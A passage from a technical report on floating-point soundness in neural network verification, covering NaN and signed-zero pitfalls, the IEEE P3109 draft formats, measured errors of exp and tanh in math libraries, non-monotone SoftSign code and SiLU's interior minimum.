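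A verifier can return "unknown" if u > 0 and "proved" otherwise, or it can return "proved" if u ≤ 0 and "unknown" otherwise. The two versions agree unless u is NaN. In that case both comparisons are false, so the first version returns "proved" and the second returns "unknown". A sound verifier must report a proof only when u ≤ 0 is true.

A final test that rejects NaN does not help if an earlier step has removed the NaN. With several rival classes, a verifier may take the largest upper limit and test only that. Some maximum functions return NaN if either argument is NaN, but others, such as C's fmax, return the non-NaN argument. Given NaN and −0.3, fmax returns −0.3, and the test passes. ReLU code that returns x if x > 0 and otherwise returns 0 also removes the NaN, turning a NaN limit into 0.

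It is safer to check that the lower limit of each box is less than or equal to the upper limit as soon as the verifier has computed the box. This check fails if either limit is NaN, but it does not catch the original errors, since [1, 1], [0, 0] and [+inf, +inf] all pass.

### Signed zero and subnormal numbers

Binary32 has two zeros, +0 and −0. They compare as equal, but 1/+0 is +inf and 1/−0 is −inf. A negative result too close to zero to represent becomes −0, so computing −exp(−200) gives −0.

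The sign of zero matters when zero is an endpoint of an interval. For 0 < x ≤ 2, 1/x takes every value from ½ upwards. If the program stores the lower endpoint as +0, dividing 1 by the two endpoints gives +inf and ½, which are the right bounds. If it stores −0, the results are −inf and ½. Sorted, they form the interval [−inf, ½], which contains only one of the true values, ½. A test for a negative lower endpoint does not detect the problem, because −0 is not less than 0.

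George and colleagues note that guarding against signed zeros can force a wider interval when the denominator's interval contains zero. The bounds need the extra width to cover the computed range, because a deployed network that divides by −0 returns −inf even if no exact quotient is negative.

Binary32 represents positive values below 2^−126 with subnormal numbers, which are evenly spaced 2^−149 apart and have fewer significant digits the smaller they are. exp(x) becomes subnormal when x falls below about −87.34. The true value of exp(−103) is about 1.32 times 2^−149, so round to nearest returns 2^−149, an error of 24 per cent. The logarithm of the returned value is −103.28 instead of −103. The rounding error is less than half the spacing, as usual, but the relative error is large because the spacing is nearly as large as exp(−103).

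Many processors have a mode that replaces subnormal results with zero, often to save time, and some also treat subnormal inputs as zero. In such a mode exp(−90) returns 0, but the true value is 8.2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, about 585,000 times the smallest subnormal. Raising the upper limit from 0 to the next floating-point number therefore no longer encloses the true value, and if the next operation also flushes its inputs, it treats the raised limit as zero. The upper limit has to be raised to the smallest normal number, 2^−126.

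The reverse mismatch can occur when the verifier keeps subnormals but the processor flushes them to zero. The verifier can then bound exp on [−91, −90] by roughly 3.0 × 10⁻⁴⁰ and 8.2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. These bounds are correct for the exact function but exclude the zero that the processor returns. The interval [0, 2^−126] contains both the exact values and zero.

### Finite results in TorchLean

TorchLean uses "finite path" for the part of an execution in which every result is a finite number, including subnormals and both zeros. An execution leaves this path when it overflows or computes 0/0, infinity minus infinity or the square root of a negative number. The model keeps subnormal results, so it does not describe processors that flush them to zero.

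Unlike the proof model FP32, the bit-level IEEE32Exec can return infinities and NaN. Lean theorems show that the two models give the same real number for addition, multiplication, division, fused multiply-add and square root if the inputs and the result are finite and any conditions specific to the operation hold.

The theorem for addition would be false without the finiteness condition. When M is added to itself, FP32 rounds the real number 2M and returns a real number, but IEEE32Exec returns +inf, which is not a real number. A second group of theorems covers the exceptional cases by changing the type of the result. The function toReal? returns the real value of a finite result and "none" for an infinity or NaN. Anyone using such a theorem must handle the "none" case before drawing a conclusion about real numbers.

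For a long sum, the condition applies to every intermediate result, so it depends on the order of the additions. For example, M + M − M overflows at the first step if evaluated from left to right, but M + (M − M) gives M. TorchLean therefore states its results on sums for a fixed order. Interval bounds can show that the condition holds. If every intermediate value has an outward-rounded box with finite limits, computed in the same order, nothing has overflowed. These theorems do not cover exp or tanh, where an overflow is most likely.

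### The IEEE P3109 draft

Overflow is more common in the small formats that many machine learning systems use to save memory and energy. IEEE authorised a project, P3109, to standardise such formats in February 2023. The June 2026 version of IEEE Working Group P3109's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) is still an unapproved draft.

One of its 8-bit formats has four significant binary digits and includes infinities. The same calculations as for binary32 give these thresholds:

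| Under round to nearest | binary32 | 8-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| exp overflows above | 88.72 | 5.45 |
| exp returns 0 below | −103.97 | −7.62 |
| tanh returns 1 above | 9.01 | 2.07 |

The draft also allows formats without infinities, where an overflow saturates to the largest finite number. In the 8-bit format with four significant bits, that number is 240. The true values of exp on [6, 7] run from 403 to 1,097, but both computed bounds are 240. Outward rounding does not help, because the draft specifies 240 even for rounding towards +∞.

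In the version with infinities, the largest finite number is 224, and outward rounding gives [224, +inf], which encloses the exact value. This holds only in the draft's mode without forced saturation, because the other two saturation modes replace the upper bound with 224. A verifier for a saturating format therefore has to store its bounds in a wider format to bound the exact function. For the computed range, [240, 240] is correct.

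*Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) explains that the operations raise no exceptions and report problems only through the values they return. A saturated 240 therefore cannot be distinguished from any other 240. A theorem with TorchLean's finiteness condition would also need a condition that rules out saturation, because the result here is finite but far from the true value.

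Each P3109 format has one zero and one NaN. IEEE Working Group P3109 dropped negative zero because an 8-bit format has only 256 codes, and in signed formats it gave that code to NaN. The sign of a zero therefore cannot put an interval's bounds in the wrong order, but division by zero always returns NaN. If a computed +0 has a nonzero true value, its reciprocal in binary32 is +inf, which is at least a valid upper bound. In a P3109 format the reciprocal is NaN, and the verifier's verdict depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison, because ordered comparisons with NaN are false, as in binary32. The P3109 draft defines two maximum operations, one that propagates NaN and one that ignores it.

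Widening a bound to the next floating-point number also works differently in the draft. IEEE 754 defines the number after +inf as +inf, but the draft defines it as NaN. In a format without infinities, the draft defines the number after the largest finite one as NaN. A verifier that widens every box this way would produce a NaN bound where the function saturates.

The draft otherwise makes bounds easier to justify. An exp or tanh offered under the standard's name must return the correctly rounded result for every input, apart from the effects of saturation. There are only 256 possible inputs, so an implementer can check them all. For an approximate version, the implementer must declare κ, the largest number of representable values by which its result can differ from the specified one. The working group's example is an exp that flushes subnormal results to zero or to the smallest normal number,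 whichever is nearer. The format has seven positive subnormals, and four of them go to zero, so κ is 4. Moving each computed bound outward by κ + 1 representable values then gives an enclosure if no bound saturates.

Directed rounding is optional, however. The draft's list of operations that every implementation must provide asks only for round to nearest.

The working group kept infinities in some formats partly because attention masks add −inf to a score to make its exponential exactly zero. In a format without infinities whose largest number is 240, the mask has to be −240. If the largest unmasked score is −224, the shifted log-sum-exp subtracts it and leaves −16 for the masked entry instead of −inf. The exponential of −16 is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which rounds to zero in the 8-bit format but not in binary32. If a program subtracts in 8 bits and computes the exponential in binary32, the masked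 entry contributes a small positive number, which a bound that assumes an exact zero does not include.

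## How accurate the exp and tanh in math libraries are

The P3109 draft requires implementers of an approximate exp to declare its maximum error. IEEE 754 has no such rule, so for binary32 and larger formats, others have to measure the error. Its size determines whether moving each endpoint outward by one floating-point number is enough, because that fix relies on the true value lying between the two neighbours of the computed one.

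*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete measurements and is updated about twice a year. The August 2025 edition covers thirteen libraries, two of them for graphics processors. Newer editions followed in February and August 2026.

### Testing every 32-bit input

In C math libraries, expf and tanhf are the binary32 versions of exp and tanh. The functions named exp and tanh are the double-precision versions, which use the 64-bit format binary64, with 53 significant binary digits.

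Binary32 has 2^32 − 2^24 finite values, about 4.3 billion, which is few enough to test them all. For each input, the test program calls the library, computes the same value to many more digits with the high-precision library MPFR, and measures the difference in ulps of the true value. Because the program tests every input, the largest difference it finds is an upper bound on the error for that library on that machine.

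Double precision has nearly 2^64 inputs, far too many to test, so Gladman and colleagues search for inputs with large errors. Their program splits the inputs into two halves, tries at least a million random inputs in each, and continues in the half where it found the larger error, until the remaining interval is small enough to test completely. In practice it keeps about twenty promising intervals at each level rather than just one, and it tests each library on the worst inputs found for the others. The largest error found is only a lower bound on the maximum error, because the search may have missed a worse input.

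| Library | expf | tanhf | exp | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU libc 2.42 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 2.21 |
| Intel Math Library 2025.2.1 | 0.506 | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.556 |
| LLVM libc 20.1.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | none |
| musl 1.2.5 | 0.502 | 2.19 | 0.511 | 2.22 |
| Apple 15.3.2 | 0.514 | 0.817 | 0.521 | 0.613 |
| AMD LibM 5.1 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 1.01 | 1.40 |
| CUDA 12.8 (Nvidia GPUs) | 1.94 | 1.82 | 0.928 | 1.48 |
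| ROCm 6.2.4 (AMD GPUs) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.929 | 0.866 |

All entries are in ulps, rounded up to three digits. The first two columns are upper bounds and the last two are the largest errors found so far.

An entry of 0.500 in the first two columns means that the function is correctly rounded. In general, an error of exactly half an ulp could also come from a tie rounded the wrong way, but exp and tanh have no ties, because midpoints between floating-point numbers are rational and the functions' values at nonzero inputs are irrational. In the exp column, LLVM's 0.500 only means that the search found no larger error.

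The one-step fix is clearly unreliable for tanhf in musl and for both functions on Nvidia's GPUs, where many networks run. Arm's library, which is not in the table, has the largest tanhf error of the thirteen libraries, at 2.59 ulps. Newlib, OpenLibm and FreeBSD have the same tanhf error as musl, 2.19 ulps. In double precision, all four also have the same worst known input for tanh, about −0.235. Gladman and colleagues take such matches as a sign of shared code.

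A verifier that works in double precision can't use the last two columns as error bounds, because it needs proven bounds and most libraries have none. Gladman and colleagues cite rigorous bounds for exp and three other double-precision functions in Intel's library, but these hold only on some domains, and Intel may have changed the code since. A library's manual is not a safe substitute for a proof. The GNU manual lists the largest known errors of its functions, but users have reported larger ones.

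All of these figures are for round to nearest. Zimmermann (2022) noted on a GNU mailing list that people who do interval arithmetic want correct rounding in every mode, and correct rounding in one mode does not guarantee it in the others. AMD's tanhf is correctly rounded to nearest, but under rounding toward zero it returns 1 at x ≈ 9.0109138, the smallest binary32 input whose tanh rounds to 1 under round to nearest. The correct result under rounding toward zero is 1 − 2^−24, so a verifier that switched to that mode to get a safe lower bound would get 1, a value that tanh never reaches.

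### Values next to a rounding boundary

A program that rounds exp correctly first computes a quick approximation with a few extra digits. If a rounding boundary lies within the approximation's margin of error, the program recomputes exp with more digits.

Take x = 2^−53 in double precision. The series for the exponential gives

exp(2^−53) = 1 + 2^−53 + 2^−107 + …

The double-precision numbers nearest to exp(2^−53) are 1 and 1 + 2^−52, which are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The exact value is above their midpoint, 1 + 2^−53, by about 2^−107, or 6 × 10⁻³³, so the correctly rounded result is 1 + 2^−52. An approximation with an error of up to 10⁻³² could fall on either side of the midpoint, so it doesn't determine which number to return.

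For an input this small, the series is enough to determine which way to round, but most hard cases have no such shortcut. *Intro to TMD*, an online introduction to the table maker's dilemma, gives the worst double-precision case for the natural logarithm between e⁴ and e⁸. After the 53 binary digits that the format keeps, the true value continues with 61 ones before the next zero, so it lies just below a double-precision number. Rounding to nearest is easy here because that number is clearly the closest. Rounding down must return the previous double-precision number, and a program needs about 115 binary digits to be sure of that.

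Chance would produce runs of about this length. If the digits after the 53rd behave as if random, a run of r equal digits should occur roughly once in 2^r inputs, so with up to 2^64 inputs the longest run should be around 64 digits. For binary32, the same estimate gives a run of about 32 digits after the first 24, or 56 digits in all. This is only slightly more than the 53 that double precision provides in hardware, which is one reason correct rounding came to binary32 first.

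In double precision, the main obstacle was the rare input that needs many more digits, because nobody knew how many. Average speed mattered less, since the quick first attempt is nearly always accurate enough. Muller (2003), in *Worst Cases for Correct Rounding of the Elementary*, presented the results of a search for the worst double-precision inputs, which let programmers limit the number of digits in the second attempt. This limit can make a large difference to the slowest calls. *Le projet CORE-MATH* (2022) cites measurements of exp in two correctly rounded libraries. The slowest call took 6,500 times as long as the average one in MathLib, and 6.6 times as long in CR-LIBM.

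### CORE-MATH and the GNU library

CORE-MATH provides correctly rounded functions for other libraries to adopt. *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* says it covers nearly all the binary32 and binary64 functions in C23, the current C standard. In 2023, LLVM's was still the only major math library that aimed for correct rounding, according to the progress report *CORE-MATH* (2023).

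The GNU C library, which most Linux systems use, has since adopted much of the code. The patch *math* (Zanella, 2024) replaced its tanhf with CORE-MATH's, which is correctly rounded in every rounding mode. The new function also had about 20 per cent lower latency on an AMD desktop processor. Zimmermann counted 21 correctly rounded binary32 functions in the GNU library in February 2025 and 31 by August. Expf was not among them, and in version 2.42 it still had the error of 0.502 ulps shown in the table.

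Double precision took longer. Version 2.43, released in January 2026, added acosh, asinh, atanh and four others, according to the release notes quoted in *Mathematical functions* (ubhofmann, 2026). With the February 2026 edition of the comparison, Zimmermann announced that every one-argument double-precision function in the older C99 standard except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh now had a correctly rounded version in at least one library.

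For tanh this is no longer true. GNU libc 2.44, released on 25 July 2026, imports correctly rounded cosh, sinh and tanh from CORE-MATH, according to Coopersmith (2026), *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*. Sourceware's *January 2026 Archives by subject* (2026) lists the patches as adding these functions for binary64 (double precision). The source code ends with a lookup in a stored table, apparently for the few inputs that are too hard for the ordinary calculation.

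LLVM's math library still had no double-precision tanh in May 2026, when Shrivastava (2026) proposed one in *Add double-precision acosh, asinh, atanh, cosh, sinh, tanh*. Intel has kept its default functions and added correctly rounded alternatives for some of them. Zimmermann explains that a programmer can therefore choose between log and cr_log. A verifier benefits from such an alternative only if its code calls it by name.

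Code size may be one reason some libraries have not adopted correctly rounded functions. When a musl developer asked how much space these functions take up, Zimmermann cited the compiled file for acosh in GNU libc 2.43, which is 57,696 bytes long.

### How far to move an endpoint

Suppose we know that a library's error is at most k ulps. Let z be the true value at an endpoint and y the computed one, so that

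|y − z| ≤ k · ulp(z),

where ulp(z) is the gap between floating-point numbers in the stretch between two powers of two that contains z. We want to know how many representable numbers we have to move y outward before it passes z. Let both be positive (for negative values, swap the two ends).

A lower bound y is unsound only if it is too high. The gaps between floating-point numbers from y down to z are all at least ulp(z), so moving y down by ⌈k⌉ steps is enough, where ⌈k⌉ is k rounded up to a whole number.

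An upper limit is unsound if it is too low. If no power of two lies between y and z, every gap on the way up is ulp(z), and ⌈k⌉ steps are again enough. If a power of two lies between them, the gaps below it are half as wide, so the limit may need up to ⌈2k⌉ steps.

For example, suppose the true value of tanh is slightly above ½ and the library returns the fourth floating-point number below ½. Adjacent floating-point numbers are 2^−24 apart just above ½ and 2^−25 apart just below it, so the error is just over 2 ulps, which musl's error bound of 2.19 ulps allows. Rounding up four times brings the upper bound to ½, which is still slightly too low, and a fifth time brings it above the true value.

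| Function | k | Steps towards zero | Steps away from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| expf or tanhf, LLVM | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| expf, GNU libc 2.42 | 0.502 | 1 | 2 |
| expf, CUDA | 1.94 | 2 | 4 |
| tanhf, musl | 2.19 | 3 | 5 |
| tanhf, Arm | 2.59 | 3 | 6 |

In the second row, an error barely above half an ulp can require two steps, but only if the true value is extremely close to a power of two. With binary32, one could test whether this ever happens for a given library, but the test is hardly worthwhile because the second step widens the interval by only about one part in ten million.

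A single outward step always fails if the inward error at an endpoint exceeds one ulp. For an upper limit, y is more than ulp(z) below z, and the gap just above y is at most ulp(z), so the next number up is still below z. For a lower limit, y is more than ulp(z) above z, so the next number down could pass z only if the gap below y were wider than ulp(z). The gap is that wide only when y is above the first power of two greater than z, and then the step ends at that power of two or higher, which is still above z.

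Zimmermann (2020), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision*, compared every result of tanhf in GNU libc 2.31 with the correctly rounded one. About 119 million results differed, and 729,782 of those were two floating-point numbers away. For these inputs, the true value is at least 1.5 ulps from the computed one, or nearly that far next to a power of two, so moving the computed value by one floating-point number does not reach it. The one-step rule therefore gives an invalid lower bound when the computed value is too high, and an invalid upper bound when it is too low.

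The rule also covers very small and very large results. Subnormal numbers are evenly spaced, and Gladman and colleagues measure errors among them in multiples of the smallest one, so ⌈k⌉ steps suffice in both directions. If the library overflows while the true value is still finite, they treat +inf as the number that would come after the largest finite one, so stepping down from +inf to the largest finite number counts as one step, as in TorchLean's model.

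The widened interval contains the real range. To contain the computed range as well, it may need to be wider when k is above ½, because a library with errors that large can return a smaller result for a larger input. Moving each computed endpoint outward by 2n − 1 steps, where n = ⌈2k⌉, is always enough. To see why, suppose that for some x below b the library returned a result 2n or more floating-point numbers above its result at b. The true value f(x) is at most n numbers below the first result, and f(b) is at most n numbers above the second, so f(x) would be at least f(b), which is impossible because f is increasing. With correct rounding n is 1, so a single step is still enough.

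If the verifier and the network use different libraries, as when a verifier on a CPU bounds a network that runs on a GPU, the relevant k is that of the GPU's library. Suppose the verifier starts from an interval that contains the real range and has binary32 endpoints. Moving each endpoint outward by a further 2k steps, rounded down to a whole number, then covers anything the GPU's library can return. For CUDA's tanhf, with k = 1.82, that is three steps. The number is the same even if the verifier's own tanh is perfect.

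### One input on two processors

While running the 2020 tests, Zimmermann noticed that the same version of the GNU library, with the same compiler and operating system, could return different results on two Intel processors. This happened with expf for an input of about 32.564632. Binary32 numbers near the result are 2^23 apart, and in units of that gap the true value is about 16,555,803.4987, almost exactly halfway between two neighbours. A Xeon E7540 returned 16,555,803, which is correctly rounded, while a Core i5-4590 returned 16,555,804.

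Both results are within the library's bound of 0.502 ulps, but the Xeon's is too low to be a sound upper limit and the Core i5's is too high to be a sound lower limit. If a verifier on the Xeon uses endpoint evaluation for an interval that ends at this input, then when the network runs on the Core i5, it can produce a number above the verifier's upper limit.

The likely cause is that the library contains two versions of expf and picks one when the program runs. One uses fused multiply-add, which multiplies and adds with a single rounding, and the other is for processors that lack it. Gladman and colleagues describe this kind of selection in both the GNU and Intel libraries. They also explain that even identical code can give different results, because some instructions, such as the fast approximate reciprocal square root, return different values on Intel and AMD processors. This may be why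 several of Intel's double-precision functions were more accurate on AMD processors.

Compiler settings can also affect accuracy. Gladman and colleagues tested Intel's library with the compiler's strict floating-point option, and warn that recompiling FreeBSD's library to use fused multiply-add might change its results slightly. An error bound therefore applies only to a particular build on a particular kind of processor.

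Accuracy also depends on the library version. AMD's tanhf had an error of 1.56 ulps in LibM 4.0, according to *CORE-MATH*, and is correctly rounded to nearest in 5.1. A verifier that relies on the newer figure is unsound on a machine that still has the older library. New versions can also introduce bugs. In January 2025, the patch *math* (Zanella, 2025) corrected GNU's new sinhf for some inputs, because its logic had been copied incorrectly from CORE-MATH. The double-precision tanh in GNU's version 2.44 crashed on x86-64 processors without fused multiply-add until a later patch, *math* (Zanella, 2026), fixed it. That patch also lists a fix for a bug that made sinh return wrong results for some inputs beyond ±36.7.

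Gladman and colleagues have published their exhaustive test program for binary32, so anyone can run it with the deployed library, compiler options and processor to get an error bound k for that combination. In double precision, the published search program can show that a claimed bound is too small, but it can't confirm that a bound holds.

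## SoftSign and SiLU: extremes that are not at the endpoints

Endpoint evaluation often fails to enclose the real range, but it does bound the computed range if the program f̂ never decreases as its floating-point input grows and the verifier calls the same f̂ as the network.

The second condition is easy to violate. A verifier that computes tanh in double precision gets an upper bound of about 15,506,078.73/2^25 on [−0.5, 0.5]. A correctly rounded binary32 tanh returns 15,506,079/2^25 at 0.5, which is above that bound.

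### Correct rounding preserves order

For the first condition, correct rounding is enough. Suppose that u < v, but that u rounds to y and v rounds to a smaller number z. Under round to nearest, u is at least as close to y as to z, so u lies at or above the midpoint between them. By the same reasoning v lies at or below the midpoint. Then v ≤ u, which contradicts u < v. (Results that overflow fit the argument if +inf stands for 2^128, the number that would come next.)

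When u ≤ v, every floating-point number at or below u is also at or below v, so rounding down cannot give a smaller result for v than for u. The same argument applies to rounding up.

Now let f be an increasing function and let f̂(x) be f(x) rounded once. For floating-point numbers a ≤ x ≤ b we have f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b), and rounding keeps the order, so

f̂(a) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ f̂(b).

The program returns one limit at a and the other at b, so no narrower interval contains the computed range. Some numbers inside the interval may never occur as outputs.

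### Libraries that are almost monotone

A library that rounds less accurately may or may not be monotone. Bagnara, Chiari and colleagues (2016), in *A Practical Approach to Interval Refinement for math.h/cmath Functions*, looked for "glitches", places where the computed function dips as its input grows and then recovers. In GNU libc 2.23 on an x86-64 machine, they found none in expf under any rounding mode. In tanhf they found none under round to nearest, one when rounding up and two when rounding down, each one floating-point number deep.

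Most glitches in other functions were also shallow and narrow, but when rounding up, atanf had a single dip that was one number deep and lasted for about 10^8 consecutive inputs.

At the time, the GNU developers did not regard this as a fault. Myers (2013), in *acoshf() is not monotonic*, closed a bug report as invalid because the library's accuracy goals explicitly excluded monotonicity. By contrast, the documentation of Java's Math class, published by OpenJDK, requires exp to be both accurate to within 1 ulp and "semi-monotonic", meaning that the computed result never falls where the exact function rises. The requirements are separate because a function can be accurate to within 1 ulp without being semi-monotonic.

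Bagnara and colleagues correct endpoint evaluation by moving each limit outward by the depth of the deepest glitch, which is one floating-point number for the tanhf they tested. The general rule based on a library's error bound moves the limits much further, by nine floating-point numbers for musl's tanhf. But limits based on a measured depth are guaranteed to contain only the computed values, and only for the library and rounding mode tested.

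A program can check whether a binary32 function of one input is monotone by evaluating it at every finite input in increasing order and comparing each result with the previous one. If no result is lower than the one before it, the function is monotone on that machine. The GNU C library's newer tanhf does not need this test because it is correctly rounded in every rounding mode.

### Interval bounds for the floating-point network

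Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, build a whole theory on the computed range. For them a neural network is a function from floating-point vectors to floating-point vectors, with every sum in a fixed order and every operation rounded to nearest. They define the interval version of an activation σ by

σ♯([a, b]) = [min σ(x), max σ(x)], over all floating-point x in [a, b].

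If some σ(x) is NaN, the result is a special element representing every floating-point value, including NaN. For addition and multiplication, they compute the operation at the four combinations of endpoints, round to nearest, and take the smallest and largest results. They note that interval arithmetic usually rounds outward to enclose the exact results.

With these definitions, every output the floating-point network can produce from a box of inputs lies in the interval computed from that box. This holds even if σ is not monotone, because σ♯ is defined as the minimum and maximum of what σ returns. Monotonicity only makes σ♯ quick to compute. If σ is correctly rounded tanh, the minimum is at a and the maximum at b, so evaluating σ at the endpoints gives σ♯ exactly.

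Their main theorem concerns how tight such bounds can be. Take any real function f of d inputs, and let f̂ be f rounded to floating point. Then some network ν with activation σ satisfies

ν♯(B) = [min f̂(x), max f̂(x)], over all floating-point x in B,

for every box B inside [−1, 1]^d. The activation has to meet some mild conditions, and Hwang and colleagues prove that correctly rounded ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several others do. Even the identity function qualifies. Over the real numbers a network with the identity as its activation can only compute affine functions, but in floating point the rounding errors of the additions supply the necessary bends.

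Hwang and colleagues were motivated by a gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Ordinary networks exceed 99 per cent, while the best networks with proofs of robustness stay below 63 per cent. They show that interval bounds themselves do not force this gap, because for any robust classifier, some network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust using intervals alone. Their proof constructs such a network, with a separate term for every box on which the target function reaches a given level. Images would require an astronomical number of terms, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that training will find such a network.

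The fixed order of the sums also matters. Ordinary floating-point addition is monotone in each argument because it rounds the exact sum once. Some hardware, however, adds many terms without rounding after each addition. Mikaitis (2023), in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, tested the matrix unit of an Nvidia A100 GPU with eight terms equal to 1 and a ninth equal to 33,554,430. The unit returned 33,554,436. Raising the ninth term to 33,554,432 lowered the result to 33,554,432.

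The unit aligns all the terms with the largest one and drops the digits that fall too far below it. The ninth term's larger value is 2^25, which moves the cutoff up by one binary digit, so the unit drops all eight ones. If a verifier used this unit to evaluate the sum at both ends of the ninth term's interval, the lower bound would be above the upper one. An affine layer on such hardware can therefore make endpoint evaluation unsound even if tanh is monotone.

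### Why SoftSign falls

SoftSign is an activation that some networks use as a cheap replacement for S-shaped functions such as tanh:

SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1).

SoftSign's derivative, 1/(|x| + 1)², is always positive, so the exact function is increasing. The code consists of an absolute value, an addition and a division, all correctly rounded under IEEE 754. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* nevertheless gives two inputs for which the larger input produces the smaller binary32 result. The code returns 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at about 15.00000286.

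The second input is three floating-point numbers above 15. The table gives the results for the numbers in between and for one more.

| Input | Rounded value of \|x\| + 1 | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 2^−20 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2 · 2^−20 | 16 + 2 · 2^−20 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3 · 2^−20 | 16 + 4 · 2^−20 | 0.93749994 |
| 15 + 4 · 2^−20 | 16 + 4 · 2^−20 | 0.9375 |

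The error starts with the addition, because binary32 numbers are 2^−20 apart just above 15 but 2^−19 apart just above 16. For every second input, adding 1 therefore gives a sum exactly halfway between two binary32 numbers. For 15 + 2^−20, the tie-breaking rule rounds the sum down, which makes the denominator too small and the quotient too large. For 15 + 3 · 2^−20, it rounds the sum up, and the quotient is below 0.9375 by 0.75 of the gap between adjacent binary32 numbers. The division then rounds the quotient down to the next binary32 number, a full gap below 0.9375.

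SoftSign is nearly flat here, so the exact function rises by only about 2^−28 from one input to the next. A rounding error of 2^−20 in the denominator moves the quotient by about 15 times that amount.

On the input interval from 15 to 15 + 4 · 2^−20, both endpoints give 0.9375, so the endpoint box contains only that number. The program also returns 0.93750006 and 0.93749994 on this interval, and the box misses both. Checking that the lower limit is not above the upper one would not catch this error, though it would catch the one on the shorter interval that ends at 15 + 3 · 2^−20, where the computed limits are reversed.

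The proof about correct rounding does not apply here because it covers functions whose result is rounded only once. A correctly rounded SoftSign would return 0.9375 for all five inputs. The actual code rounds each operation correctly, but x appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and a larger denominator makes the quotient smaller.

Bounding each operation separately avoids the problem. On the same interval, the numerator lies between 15 and 15 + 4 · 2^−20 and the denominator between 16 and 16 + 4 · 2^−20. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the largest by the smallest, gives about [0.93749976, 0.93750024], which contains all the computed values. However, this method can give much wider bounds than necessary. On [0, 100] it gives [0, 100], although the function never reaches 1.

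Another remedy is to compute SoftSign for x ≥ 0 as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs only once. Each step of this formula is monotone after rounding, so the whole program is monotone and endpoint evaluation gives its computed range exactly. However, the new formula is less accurate near zero. It returns 0 for every positive x up to 2^−24, because 1 + x rounds to 1. TorchLean's tanh has a similar form, with a single exponential, so it is monotone wherever its exp is. The formula (exp(2x) − 1)/(exp(2x) + 1) uses the exponential twice, so its extremes may fall between the endpoints, as with the original SoftSign code.

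### Can software verifiers detect it?

The SoftSign example comes from NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs. Each contains a piece of neural network code and a property it should satisfy, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output". The code ranges from single mathematical functions to networks with about 170,000 parameters. Of the 912 properties, 450 are known to hold and 462 to fail. For the mathematical functions and activations, these results come from checking every binary32 input. The 57 properties of activations were all chosen because they resemble facts about the exact functions, but 13 of them fail in binary32.

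Unlike most neural network verifiers, software verifiers reason about the floating-point operations in the code. The designers ran the 2024 competition versions of eight software verifiers, with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, an incorrect one on 3 per cent, and none on the rest.

CBMC answered most often, with 371 correct verdicts and 121 incorrect ones, all of them false alarms. Of the eight tools, only PeSCo gave unsound answers, declaring false properties proved in 10 cases. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. A 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct verdicts and 10 incorrect ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none incorrect.

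The results of expf and tanhf depend on the math library, so the designers repeated the test on the 180 programs that call it, adding the source code of musl or CORE-MATH for the verifiers to analyse. The table counts verdicts, right or wrong, for the six verifiers that reached more than two verdicts.

| Verifier | Without library code | With musl | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 169 | 57 | 120 |
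| Pinaka | 127 | 58 | 67 |
| ESBMC | 66 | 54 | 35 |
| UAutomizer | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 3 | 37 | 7 |
| CPAChecker | 0 | 27 | 4 |

With musl's code, CBMC and Pinaka gave fewer verdicts, which is an improvement because nearly all the incorrect ones disappeared and almost all the correct ones remained. PeSCo and CPAChecker answered more often, but most of their verdicts with musl were wrong.

Some of the errors may be matters of definition, because the benchmark's answers assume correctly rounded library functions, and a property of tanhf can hold for one library and fail for another. SoftSign does not have this ambiguity because the only function its code calls is absolute value.

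The designers use endpoint evaluation in one category, Hopfield networks, which restore flipped signs in a vector. These networks are monotone in exact arithmetic, so the designers evaluate each one at its lowest and highest inputs and treat the outputs as proven bounds. With the SoftSign code above, the upper bound can be too low.

In the network with 32 entries and two time steps, every entry is 1 at the highest input. The first step turns each entry into 0.5, the second adds them to get 16, and SoftSign returns 15,790,321/2^24. If one entry is lowered to 1 − 12 · 2^−20, the first step turns it into 0.5 − 3 · 2^−20, the sum becomes 16 − 3 · 2^−20, and SoftSign returns 15,790,322/2^24. The smaller input gives the larger output, and the two outputs are adjacent binary32 numbers. Loosening the limit slightly would cover the difference.

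### SiLU and other functions that turn

For some activations endpoint evaluation fails even in exact arithmetic. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input:

SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^−x).

On [−3, 0] its endpoint values are about −0.1423 and 0. But SiLU(−1) is about −0.2689, far below both.

The derivative of SiLU has the same sign as 1 + x + e^x, which increases with x and so is zero at only one point, x* ≈ −1.27846. SiLU therefore decreases until x* and increases after it. Since e^(x*) = −(1 + x*), the minimum value simplifies to x* + 1, or about −0.27846.

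The endpoint box therefore misses almost half of the real range. Moving its lower limit outward by a few floating-point numbers does not fix this, because about 8.2 million binary32 numbers lie between that limit and the true minimum.

The correct rule adds the points where the function turns. If f is continuous and has finitely many turning points, its range on [a, b] runs from the smallest to the largest of f(a), f(b) and the values of f at the turning points inside [a, b]. For SiLU this gives three cases:

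- If b ≤ x*, the range is [f(b), f(a)].
- If a ≥ x*, the range is [f(a), f(b)].
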